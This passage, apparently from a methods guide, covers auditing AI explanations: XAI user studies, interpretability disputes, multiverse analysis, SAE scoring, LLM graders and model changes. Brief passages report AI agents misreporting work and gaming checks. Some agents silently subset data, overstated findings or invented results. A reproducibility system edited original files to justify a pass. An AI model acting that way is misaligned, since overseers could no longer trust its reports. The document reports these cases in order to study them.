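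Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, even though together they contained every answer. One participant, who had wrongly read a feature ranking from the curves, saw a similar ranking in the SHAP chart and took this as proof that the method was sound.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Each person answered ten questions about one type of explanation. The explanation contained the answers to only four of them, and the right choice for the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The 54 people who saw SHAP charts without further help got 67.6% of the answerable questions right and 49.3% of all ten, which implies about 37% on the unanswerable ones. People who saw the curves had a lower overall accuracy of 40.1%.

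Other participants could practise with a chatbot before the test, but not use it during the test. One version pointed out when a question went beyond the SHAP chart, and overall accuracy rose to 61.5%. Another version also supplied an explanation that answered the question, and accuracy rose to 76.0%. Some of the gain may come from extra practice, since the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about ten. But the two chatbot groups took almost equally long, so time doesn't explain the difference in their accuracy. Accuracy also rose on the answerable questions, so people hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell".

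### What readers have seen before

A suggested interpretation can influence how someone reads the evidence. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers check language models' descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features against texts that activate those features. Two looked at the texts before the descriptions. The third read the descriptions first and three times rejected a description that later turned out to fit.

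In one of these cases, the suggested description was "missing". The researcher searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and marked the description as inadequate. But the texts did express the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". The researcher rejected the suggestion by taking its wording too literally, whereas the worry about anchoring is often that people may accept a suggestion too readily. Kim and colleagues recommend showing the evidence first. That is sensible, but the three people in the study chose their own reading order, so we can't tell whether the order or the person caused the errors. An auditor could find out by assigning the order at random.

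The three researchers agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66 between pairs, though only 33 features had judgements from more than one of them. Scored against reference labels, where 1 is perfect, each session reached 0.37 to 0.41 alone and the three together reached 0.62. This gain came mainly from replacing labels that a classifier had filled in, which made up many of the labels in each session. The researchers' own judgements already scored 0.60 to 0.65 before any pooling, and majority voting corrected a net nine labels out of 233. The reference labels were one author's judgements, made with help from a language model.

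Readers may also apply an explanation of one system to another. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, describe a case where body mass index affects the predicted risks of heart disease and diabetes equally, but chest pain matters more for heart disease. Someone who has learned the heart disease model may therefore give chest pain too much weight when predicting the diabetes model's output.

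Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in two experiments, one on these diseases and the other on fine and coarse particles in air pollution. Some participants saw an explanation of only one system, and others saw a separate explanation for each. Another group learned the second system as a set of changes to the first, such as "the same, but chest pain counts half as much". People in this group predicted the AI's outputs most accurately and remembered the factors best, although the explanations took more mental effort. The auditor can test for the same problem by showing people a chart for a personal loan and then asking what the bank's mortgage model would do.

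### Why user studies of explanations disagree

Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people make better decisions, with conflicting results. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) studied factory workers at Siemens, radiologists and online workers without relevant expertise. Radiologists who saw explanations identified lung lesions more precisely than those who saw only the AI's answer. By contrast, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found no evidence that explanations based on features, examples or both improved how people relied on AI advice.

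Those two studies measured different outcomes, which is a common reason studies disagree. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 user studies and found that researchers have no agreed definitions of what to measure. An explanation that raises trust counts as a success in a study of trust, even if it makes people follow wrong advice.

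Participants also differ in more than one kind of expertise. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compares 37 studies and recommends reporting people's knowledge of the subject, of data analysis and of AI separately. An experienced loan officer may know nothing about Shapley values, and a data scientist who understands a chart of them may not know which debts are normal for a farmer. Experts in a subject can often decide from the raw data, so they may rely less on an explanation of a single case. Results from online volunteers may therefore not apply to them.

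Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of such experiments, points out that people may not need the AI if a task is too easy. Explanations can help most when they expose the AI's errors. In an experiment with 286 people, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) found that people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made the mistake easier to spot. The same explanation method could therefore work well in one task and do nothing in another where the explanation is hard to check.

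Even the choice of cases within a task can change the result. The first experiment in *Selective Explanations* used a fixed set of cases and found no significant benefit from selective explanations. When the researchers drew cases at random in a second experiment, selective explanations improved decisions and made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but with the fixed set there was again no significant benefit. Similarly, if an auditor shows every reader the same three refusals, the results may depend more on those refusals than on the explanation method.

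*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments and estimated how much more accurate people could have been if they had fully used the information in the explained features. Compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, accuracy could have risen by roughly 10% when people judged whether a text was deceptive and 15% when they judged whether a review was positive. This upper limit helps an auditor interpret a null result. If it is near zero, the explanation has little to add, and a clearer chart won't help. If it is high, readers may be missing useful information.

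### Replications and meta-analyses

Meta-analyses combine many experiments, so they depend less on any one choice of task or participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles in which people chose between set options. People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received the advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

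In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a much larger analysis of help from generative AI in general, using AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

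Both findings repeat the pattern from the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, where the figures were 0.64 and −0.23. This is a strong replication of the overall pattern, because the two sets of studies barely overlap and the earlier one mostly covered AI that was not generative. But the pattern is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because about 93% of the variation in the effect of AI help reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error. The bank therefore can't assume its loan officers would improve by anything close to 0.53.

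Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002) and smaller gains among crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay (*p* < 0.001). The first result seems to conflict with the small benefit Haag found. However, Vaccaro and colleagues compared separate experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI. They also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and describe the results as exploratory. Haag's figures come from comparing people who got AI advice with and without explanations, so they are better evidence of what an explanation adds.

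Neither meta-analysis measured whether readers understood an explanation the same way. The bank officers' average accuracy could rise by two points because everyone improved slightly, or because half of them improved by ten points and the rest got worse by six. In the second case, but not the first, an applicant's result would depend heavily on which officer read the chart.

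## Comparing analysts and studies of the same model

Expert analysts can disagree about a model, as loan officers can about a chart. Analysts also choose how to produce the evidence, which gives them more ways to differ. If the bank's engineer and a consultant trace the same refusals to different mechanisms, one of them may be wrong, or each may have found part of the cause.

### Two accounts of one small network

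A well-documented dispute of this kind concerns small networks that combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Five items have 120 permutations, and applying one after another always gives one of the same 120. The network receives two permutations and has to output the one that results from combining them. Researchers can check all 14,400 possible inputs, and mathematicians have long understood the task.

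Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In this account, the network looks up two matrices, multiplies them in its hidden layer and picks the permutation whose matrix best matches the product. The team found that the output scores followed the predicted pattern, that the input and output weights contained the matrices, and that the hidden layer contained the products. Removing the parts that the algorithm uses ruined performance, while removing the rest did not hurt it.

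Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They argued that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all permutations that move the first item to fifth place. When a neuron fires, it rules out one such set for the combined permutation. There are 25 possible pairings of an item with a place, and knowing which ones hold identifies the answer.

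Stander and colleagues found that most of the earlier evidence for the matrix account fitted their coset account equally well, and they could not reproduce the rest. Apart from one trivial case, they saw no sign that the networks stored or multiplied matrices. When they changed the hidden layer to make negative values positive instead of setting them to zero, the networks' error fell, which the coset account explains but the matrix account does not.

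Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that both teams had described single neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons combine to produce an answer. With four items, for example, the matrices can describe the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical faces, and each permutation of the items rearranges its four corners. A neuron's response to a permutation depends only on what happens to one corner, and the permutations that do the same thing to that corner form a coset. The response is also a combination of the numbers in the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found.

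The new account also explains a result that the first team had left unexplained. With five items, networks learn one kind of matrix much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rarer one.

To compare the explanations, the researchers turned each one into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. Running every input through a network gives its exact accuracy, but took 2.2 seconds on average. A good explanation should let the program skip some of this work, but the program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't specify. The program based on cosets guaranteed only 0% accuracy for each of 100 networks. The program based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to run every input.

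For roughly half of the networks, however, the new program also gave no guarantee, and many of these networks departed from the new explanation in identifiable ways. A failed guarantee does not refute an explanation, because someone might write a better program. But Wu and colleagues also found that the earlier tests only weakly supported the coset explanation. When they repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not describe, the results went in the same direction as Stander's. To choose between two explanations, an analyst needs a test where the two predict different results.

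### Running every defensible analysis

A dispute between two teams shows that a conclusion can change, but not how often it does. Social science has larger comparisons. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

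One analyst can make a similar comparison with a multiverse analysis, which means listing the choices a competent analyst could defend, running every combination and comparing the conclusions. Ajay Mahale did this for circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*, using GPT-2 and the task of working out who receives an object, as in the sentence about Ana and Tom. He varied seven choices and took every option from published work.

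| Choice | Options | Flip rate if all analysts choose the same option |
|---|---|---|
| How to score connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| What replaces a removed connection's activity | 7 | 70.1% |
| Which altered prompts supply the replacement | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to measure the circuit's performance | 4 | 59.4% |
| Where to set the cut-off for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Which prompt wording to use | 2 | 72.3% |
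| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

Two of the seven replacement methods don't use altered prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways to combine a replacement method with a choice of altered prompts. The full plan had 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off, so only 7,561 specifications produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim, which was a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Each claim covered whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and how many components it involves.

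Mahale calculated the flip rate, the chance that two specifications disagree, from the number that led to each conclusion. If *n*₁ of *N* specifications lead to the first conclusion, *n*₂ to the second and so on, then

flip rate = 1 − [*n*₁(*n*₁ − 1) + *n*₂(*n*₂ − 1) + …] / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Suppose ten analyses of the bank's model each give one main reason for refusals, with debt given in five, income in three and time in the job in two. The flip rate is 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90 = 69%. The modal share, the fraction of analyses that give the most common answer, is 50%.

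Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. With nine different statements, the highest possible rate was about 89%, which would have required all nine to be equally common. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers. The next (28.5%) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. Two companies could do equally defensible work on the same model and file these contradictory statements.

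Analysts could not solve the problem by agreeing on any single choice. Even if they all measured performance in the same way, 59.4% of pairs would still conflict. Much of the conflict comes from circuit size, which analysts set only indirectly, through their other choices. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%.

That average combines very different rates for large and small circuits. With the original statements and size held fixed, the overall rate was almost the same, at 27.5%. But over a third of the circuits had 5,000 or more connections, and circuits of the same size in that range always gave the same statement. At each smaller size, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, so an auditor given a small circuit should expect instability closer to those figures. The circuits were still informative, because random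 circuits of matching size had a higher flip rate of 42.3%.

The discarded specifications also affect the result. One performance measure kept nearly all of its 3,960 specifications and another kept only 877, so the first supplied 52% of the claims instead of a quarter. A different cut-off rule could have given a different flip rate. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M and set its success criteria, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. No results seem to have been published since.

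### Scores for feature descriptions

An analyst's choices can also outweigh the differences a study sets out to measure. Researchers often use description scores to compare sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs. One language model, the explainer, describes each feature, and another scores the description. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four parts of this process separately to see what affects the scores. They used about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

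The table gives intraclass correlations (ICCs) for two of the four scores. Detection measures whether the scorer can tell from the description which texts activate the feature. Simulation measures how well the scorer predicts the feature's activity word by word.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
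| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording the description made little difference to these two scores, but drawing new examples from the same collection put the features in an almost entirely different order. With an ICC of 0.18, scores would have to be averaged over about 14 draws to reach 0.75, the level that van der Ben and colleagues call good. A third score, fuzzing, never had an ICC above 0.35, even when only the wording changed.

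The four choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw of examples alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the collection of texts accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that published comparisons between designs may reflect differences in scoring procedure rather than in the designs themselves.

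A low ICC is a stronger reason to avoid picking out the "best" features than to avoid comparing averages, because random errors in single features partly cancel out in an average over 250 of them. But the mean simulation score on Pythia still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection of texts, so it isn't safe to compare means from two studies that used different collections.

Low agreement between collections may also reflect real differences in the text. A feature that responds to computer code will find little of it in Wikipedia, so a lower score there could be correct. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this point, but they found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text. Agreement was also almost as low when they drew different examples from the same collection. For detection on Pythia, the ICC was 0.18 between draws from one collection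 and 0.15 between collections, so most of the disagreement can be explained without assuming that features specialise in certain kinds of text.

The descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores varied substantially, so an engineer who compared only the descriptions would miss the problem.

### AI agents as analysts

AI agents can now carry out whole analyses, which makes it easy to get a second one. But the same agent may reach a different conclusion when it runs again. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tested agents on models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, so the right answer was known. One model answered yes to buying a car if the car was from 2010 or earlier, and an agent found this rule in all five runs.

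Another model's rule combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower. The same agent gave five answers, which correctly predicted 47%, 57%, 76%, 77% and 87% of the model's decisions on new cases. None matched the full rule. The most accurate answer used price, which the true rule ignores, and left out horsepower. Wang and colleagues drop the highest and lowest results and average the rest, which here gives 70%. This makes the agent's score steadier, but an auditor who needs the rule would still have several candidate rules.

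She also can't rely on checking an agent against published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 describe the components of circuits from earlier studies. Its results varied substantially between runs but often matched the published descriptions. For one well-known circuit, however, the model could list the components and their roles from memory. The agent also used experimental results, because its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers mixed enough noise into them.

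The published descriptions were not always right either. Earlier researchers had called one component a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that rejects that label may have found a mistake in the earlier work.

Agents that analyse ordinary data have similar problems. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets, including the one on red cards, with agents based on four language models. An AI reviewer rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results, but the rest still reached opposing conclusions. Depending on the dataset, agents supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when the prompt strongly encouraged them to find support than when it called the hypothesis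 implausible. The reviewer rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement, but the difference remained among those that passed. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible had a modest effect.

*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses to test. The agents disagreed much as human teams had. Perfect agreement would not necessarily have been better, because if every agent prefers the same method when none is clearly best, readers can't see how much the conclusion depends on that preference. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) therefore recommends many runs with models from at least two providers.

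Free-running agents can also reveal choices that a planned multiverse leaves out. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses did not fit the prepared categories. Mahale's grid has a similar gap, because it includes only methods that one software library supports.

### When a language model does the measuring

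Researchers sometimes use a language model only to produce numbers, which they then analyse themselves. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score 1,946 calls in which executives answered analysts' questions. The models received the same transcripts, definitions and scales for 13 measures, such as sentiment, uncertainty and integrity.

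The average rank correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but only 0.32 for integrity. It was lowest, at 0.23, for a measure that seemed to require little interpretation, in which the models had to count specific items such as names, dates and amounts of money, and divide by the number of words. Precise instructions therefore don't guarantee consistent measurement. For some measures, the choice of model also changed the sign of the estimated relation between the score and the share price's reaction.

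Generalizability theory can estimate how much averaging scores across models would help. Real differences between calls accounted for 34.4% of the variance, models' overall strictness or leniency for 33.4%, and differences in how models reacted to particular calls for 32.2%. For ranking calls, one model has a reliability of 0.344/(0.344 + 0.322) = 0.52, and an average over seven models has 0.88. For exact scores, the figures are 0.34 and 0.79. The seven-model average reached a reliability of 0.80 for ranking on 10 of the 13 measures, but for exact scores on only five.

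Most of these were cheap models available in late 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained. The models agreed most on sentiment, yet their average sentiment score correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure based on word lists. That measure may also be flawed, so the low correlation does not show which is closer to the truth.

### Rerunning published work

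Before comparing two studies, the auditor should check that each study's results can be reproduced. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that reruns the code behind interpretability research. They applied it to 30 projects, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents, and more than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check.

Some failures were serious. One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's scores and the full model's, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Another agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported a hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A project by human researchers lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a file that would not open.

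The 90% figure doesn't mean that nearly all the conclusions were false, because a missing software package or repetitive code could count as a failure. The system also ran three times on each project, and a check counted as failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed sound work 10% of the time, and the mistakes were independent, three runs would wrongly fail it 27% of the time.

Three of the study's authors reviewed the same projects, with only one assessing each project, and found 87 problems. The system found 67 of these and missed 20. It also found 51 others, mostly in areas that take people a long time to check. In early tests, it sometimes edited the original files to justify a pass. The auditor should therefore give such a system a read-only copy and have a person review its findings.

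### Getting more from a second analysis

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the dispute over permutation networks to argue for continuous review. They want a shared platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticism long after a paper is published. The community would turn the most useful checks into guidelines, and a tracking system would record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim. They present this as a starting point for debate, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

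Shared protocols help, but the auditor should choose carefully what to standardise. Stander and colleagues copied the earlier setup exactly and still reached a different conclusion. Analysts who use the same settings may also get the same result only because they share a bad choice. The auditor should fix whatever defines the question, such as the model version, the loan files and the form of the claim. Where several methods are defensible, she should let the analysts choose, and record what they chose.

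A second analyst should work without seeing the first one's results. For the bank's refusal circuit, the consultant would get the model, the files and the question, but not the engineer's circuit or her label "missed payments". If the second analyst is an AI agent, the auditor should start a new conversation with a model from another provider and avoid hinting at the expected answer. She should also prefer tasks without a published solution, since the agent might remember a published one.

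Before comparing notes, both analysts should write down their predictions for specific tests, such as removing a missed payment from a file or switching off a component. The auditor can then run the tests on which they disagree. If they agree on every test she can run, she can report their predictions but has no basis for preferring one mechanism over the other.

The last step is to repeat the analysis on new models, starting with copies trained from different seeds. Chughtai and colleagues found that such copies learned different sets of matrices while using what the researchers considered the same algorithm. Wu and colleagues might have thought their explanation was complete if they had tested only one network and it happened to fit. The engineer should therefore say in advance which parts of her finding she expects to recur. She might expect every copy of the bank's model to detect missed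 payments, but not to use the same neurons. She can then try a model of a different size or design, and should report how many models her explanation fits and how many it doesn't.

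## Moving the system to a new environment

The bank's second branch has different customers and may also run a newer version of the system, or give it different tools or a different system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts before every request). The system also now decides real applications, whereas before it had only handled test files. The auditor needs a separate test for each change.

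| What changes | What to hold fixed | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Model version, explanation software, comparison group | Files from both branches, run through one system |
| System | The files | Old and new systems on the same files, changing one component at a time |
| Test to real use | Model version, prompts, tools and requests | Real requests as they happened, and the same requests replayed in the test setup |

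If the branch changed its customers and its software on the same day, she can still separate the two effects by running both branches' files through both systems.

### New customers, same model

If an unaltered model's explanations look different at the second branch, the model may be relying on different features for the files there. For example, a model that ignores debts below $15,000 would rarely use debt at a branch where few people owe more. The explanation software may also work badly on unfamiliar files. Separately, debt may not predict who will repay at the second branch, but explanations can't reveal this because they describe the model and not the customers.

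To tell these cases apart, the auditor can replace each applicant's debt with debts from the comparison group and record the average change in the score. That change should be about the same size as the SHAP value for debt, with the opposite sign, although interactions between features cause some difference. She then checks how many borrowers with similar scores repaid. The table shows what she might find.

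| | First branch | Second branch: model behaves differently | Second branch: explanation method fails | Second branch: world differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score when typical debts replace the applicants' own | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Average SHAP value for debt | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Repayment rate at scores near 0.60 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 70% |

Several of these can happen at once. The last row takes months to fill in and covers only people who got a loan. If the model behaves differently at the second branch, the auditor can pick out similar files from the first. If debt matters as little in those files as it does at the second branch, the mix of customers explains the difference.

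Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, made a similar move from elite to university football. They collected data on almost 5,400 matches from five top European leagues and trained models on about 80% of them to predict the goal difference from 17 event counts, such as shots and tackles. They then explained the models' predictions for elite matches held back from training and for 17 matches played by one Taiwanese university team. The table gives rank correlations between lists of important features, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

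| Comparison | Elite matches | University matches |
|---|---|---|
| Random forests trained with different seeds | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Neural networks trained with different seeds | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| SHAP and a second method, random forest | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| SHAP and a second method, neural network | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The neural networks' feature rankings agreed for elite football but barely agreed for the students, judged against the standard deviation of 0.25 for correlations between random orderings of 17 features. Goalkeepers' saves rose from eighth place to second in the networks' SHAP rankings.

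The instability may have arisen because networks with different seeds learned similar rules for elite matches, then extended them differently to unfamiliar ones. This explanation is likelier than Tsai and colleagues' suggestion that no clear hierarchy of important actions may have formed in university football, because the random forests gave almost identical rankings on the same 17 matches. The forests' ranking could still be wrong. No model had trained on university results, and the study doesn't report how well any of them predicted those results, so it can't show what wins a university match.

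Some of the disagreement between methods may come from their design. The second method moves one event count at a time to a level set by elite matches and records how far the prediction shifts. If students complete far fewer passes than professionals, the method changes their pass count by an especially large amount. The university matches also varied in length, which affects every count. The researchers could easily check for this by converting the counts to rates per minute. They could just as easily draw random sets of 17 elite matches to see how much of the instability comes from having so few matches.

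Feature rankings agreed closely across the five elite leagues. But the models had trained on all five, so this doesn't test whether the rankings hold in a new league. A harder test would be to train on four leagues and explain predictions for the fifth, leaving out each league in turn.

The same design works for hospitals, where the auditor should report accuracy and explanations for each site. Suppose a pneumonia model is about 90% accurate at each of three hospitals. Covering the scanner's label in the corner of the X-ray changes the diagnosis in 1% of cases at one hospital, 2% at another and 25% at the third. Perhaps the third hospital uses a particular scanner for its sickest patients, so the label helps the model predict pneumonia there. An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss this until the hospital replaced the scanner. The average of 9% would also mislead, because none of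 the hospitals has a rate close to it.

### Scores for shifted data

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes an Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) for comparing explanation methods across such changes:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the average distance between an explanation and those that result from small changes. Separate versions of the index cover added noise, duplicated features, model updates, shifted data and consecutive points in time. An auditor should report each version's score separately, because a combined score could hide a failure on the change the bank is about to make.

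The ERI also depends on the units used for the contributions. The two runs compared in the chapter on measures differed by a Euclidean distance of 0.028, which gives an ERI of 0.97. If the software reported the same contributions in percentage points, the distance would be 2.8 and the ERI 0.26. Scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies use the same units or a distance that ignores scale.

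When the data shifts, the paper's formal requirement limits only how far the average explanation may move, so it can miss large changes in individual explanations that cancel each other out.

The accompanying benchmark, ERI-Bench, uses brain recordings, activity sensors, Norwegian electricity demand and small photographs. Gradient-based and Shapley-based explanations were often unstable, while measures of statistical dependence scored higher. However, some of those measures, such as mutual information, describe a whole data set and don't explain single predictions, so they can't replace SHAP in an applicant's letter.

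### Features inside the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also become less faithful on text that differs from its training text. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a change in the directions along which the model's internal activity is concentrated. An SAE learns the directions that matter in its training text. New text can shift the activity towards other directions, which the SAE captures poorly.

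In the simplest case, all the old activity lies along one line and all the new activity along another. If the lines are 10 degrees apart, projecting the new activity onto the old line loses 3% of its squared size. At 30 degrees, the loss is 25%. Lim and colleagues generalize this to many dimensions, proving that the avoidable loss lies between two multiples of the squared gap between the old and new directions.

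The researchers tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders, which are similar but predict the output of one part of a model from its input. The new text came from later web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to make models invent facts. To measure faithfulness, the researchers removed the 32 features that the explanation ranked highest and recorded how much the model's support for its answer fell, so a higher score means a more faithful explanation. They then repaired the SAEs and transcoders by rotating the old directions towards the new activity and refitting them. The repair took under three seconds for the two main models and needed only about 2,000 samples of new activity.

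For GPT-2, the repair raised the score from 0.67 to 0.81 for an SAE on financial filings, and from 0.74 to 0.96 for a transcoder on the prompts about invented facts. For an SAE on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. These comparisons all use the new text, so they show how much faithfulness the repair recovered, not how much the shift had reduced it.

Measuring the geometric gap is also a poor substitute for testing faithfulness directly. On the prompts about invented facts, rotation alone closed the gap completely, yet the transcoder's score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left most of the gap but raised the score to 0.85.

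The bank's engineer would need to check her labels again after such a repair. The same features still activate on the same files, but their effects on the output may look different. In one example where the correct next word was "American", the three leading features together favoured unrelated words over nationalities under the original dictionary, but favoured nationalities after the repair.

### A new version of the system

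When the system changes, the auditor keeps the files fixed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used this design in a preregistered study, which means that the hypotheses and analyses were set before data collection. Twelve language models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study included five pairs of older and newer models:

| Change of model | Average change in score |
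|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and they did not all go in the same direction. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but the risk is not limited to them. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 mid-year would have seen marks fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation even if the pupils' writing had not changed.

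The usual check on an AI grader, how well its scores correlate with human scores, would not have revealed how strict each model was. The correlations for all 12 models fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models' scores differed by 219 points on average. Asking a model to score each essay several times made its scores steadier but no less harsh.

Agreement with human scores, measured by a form of kappa, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that new versions would change strictness and leave agreement about the same. A drop in agreement can therefore serve as a warning, but detecting one takes more essays than comparing scores directly, and it doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more lenient.

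All the models ran on one hosted platform, so a shift could come from the model or from the way the platform ran it, including the batch and hardware effects described earlier. To tell these causes apart, an auditor must use a model with downloadable weights and change one component at a time, including the prompt. Rewording the scoring instructions left the models' order of strictness nearly the same in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56).

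### Catching a change with fixed cases

A fixed set of test cases can reveal an unannounced change. The auditor saves a set of files, runs them through the system on the day it goes live, and reruns them on a schedule. She compares each file's new output with its earlier output, so differences between files don't affect the comparison.

If the change in an essay's score from one version to the next has a standard deviation of 50 points across essays, the standard error of the average change with 20 essays is 50/√20 ≈ 11 points. Only an average change above about 23 points would then be significant, so a shift of 133 points would be obvious but one of 19 would usually be missed. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points and the threshold to about 10. This matches Sunkavalli's finding that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while detecting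 the smallest took about 100.

For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor should also check which way the decisions changed. Suppose she reruns 200 saved loan files, and 6 decisions change on the old system and 20 on the new one. If 17 of the 20 went from approval to refusal, the new system is probably stricter, since random changes equally likely to go either way would be that lopsided only about once in 400 times. She should also compare the stated reasons, which can change even when the decisions don't.

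There is less evidence on hidden changes to hosted models. The essay study used 12 fixed essays to check whether each model had changed. These checks revealed that the platform had withdrawn Sonnet 4 partway through, but any failed request would have shown that. The study reports no case of a model's scores changing while its name stayed the same, but it was short and ran only three rounds of checks, so it could easily have missed one. The results show that a small fixed set of essays could detect a large hidden change, but not how often providers make such changes.

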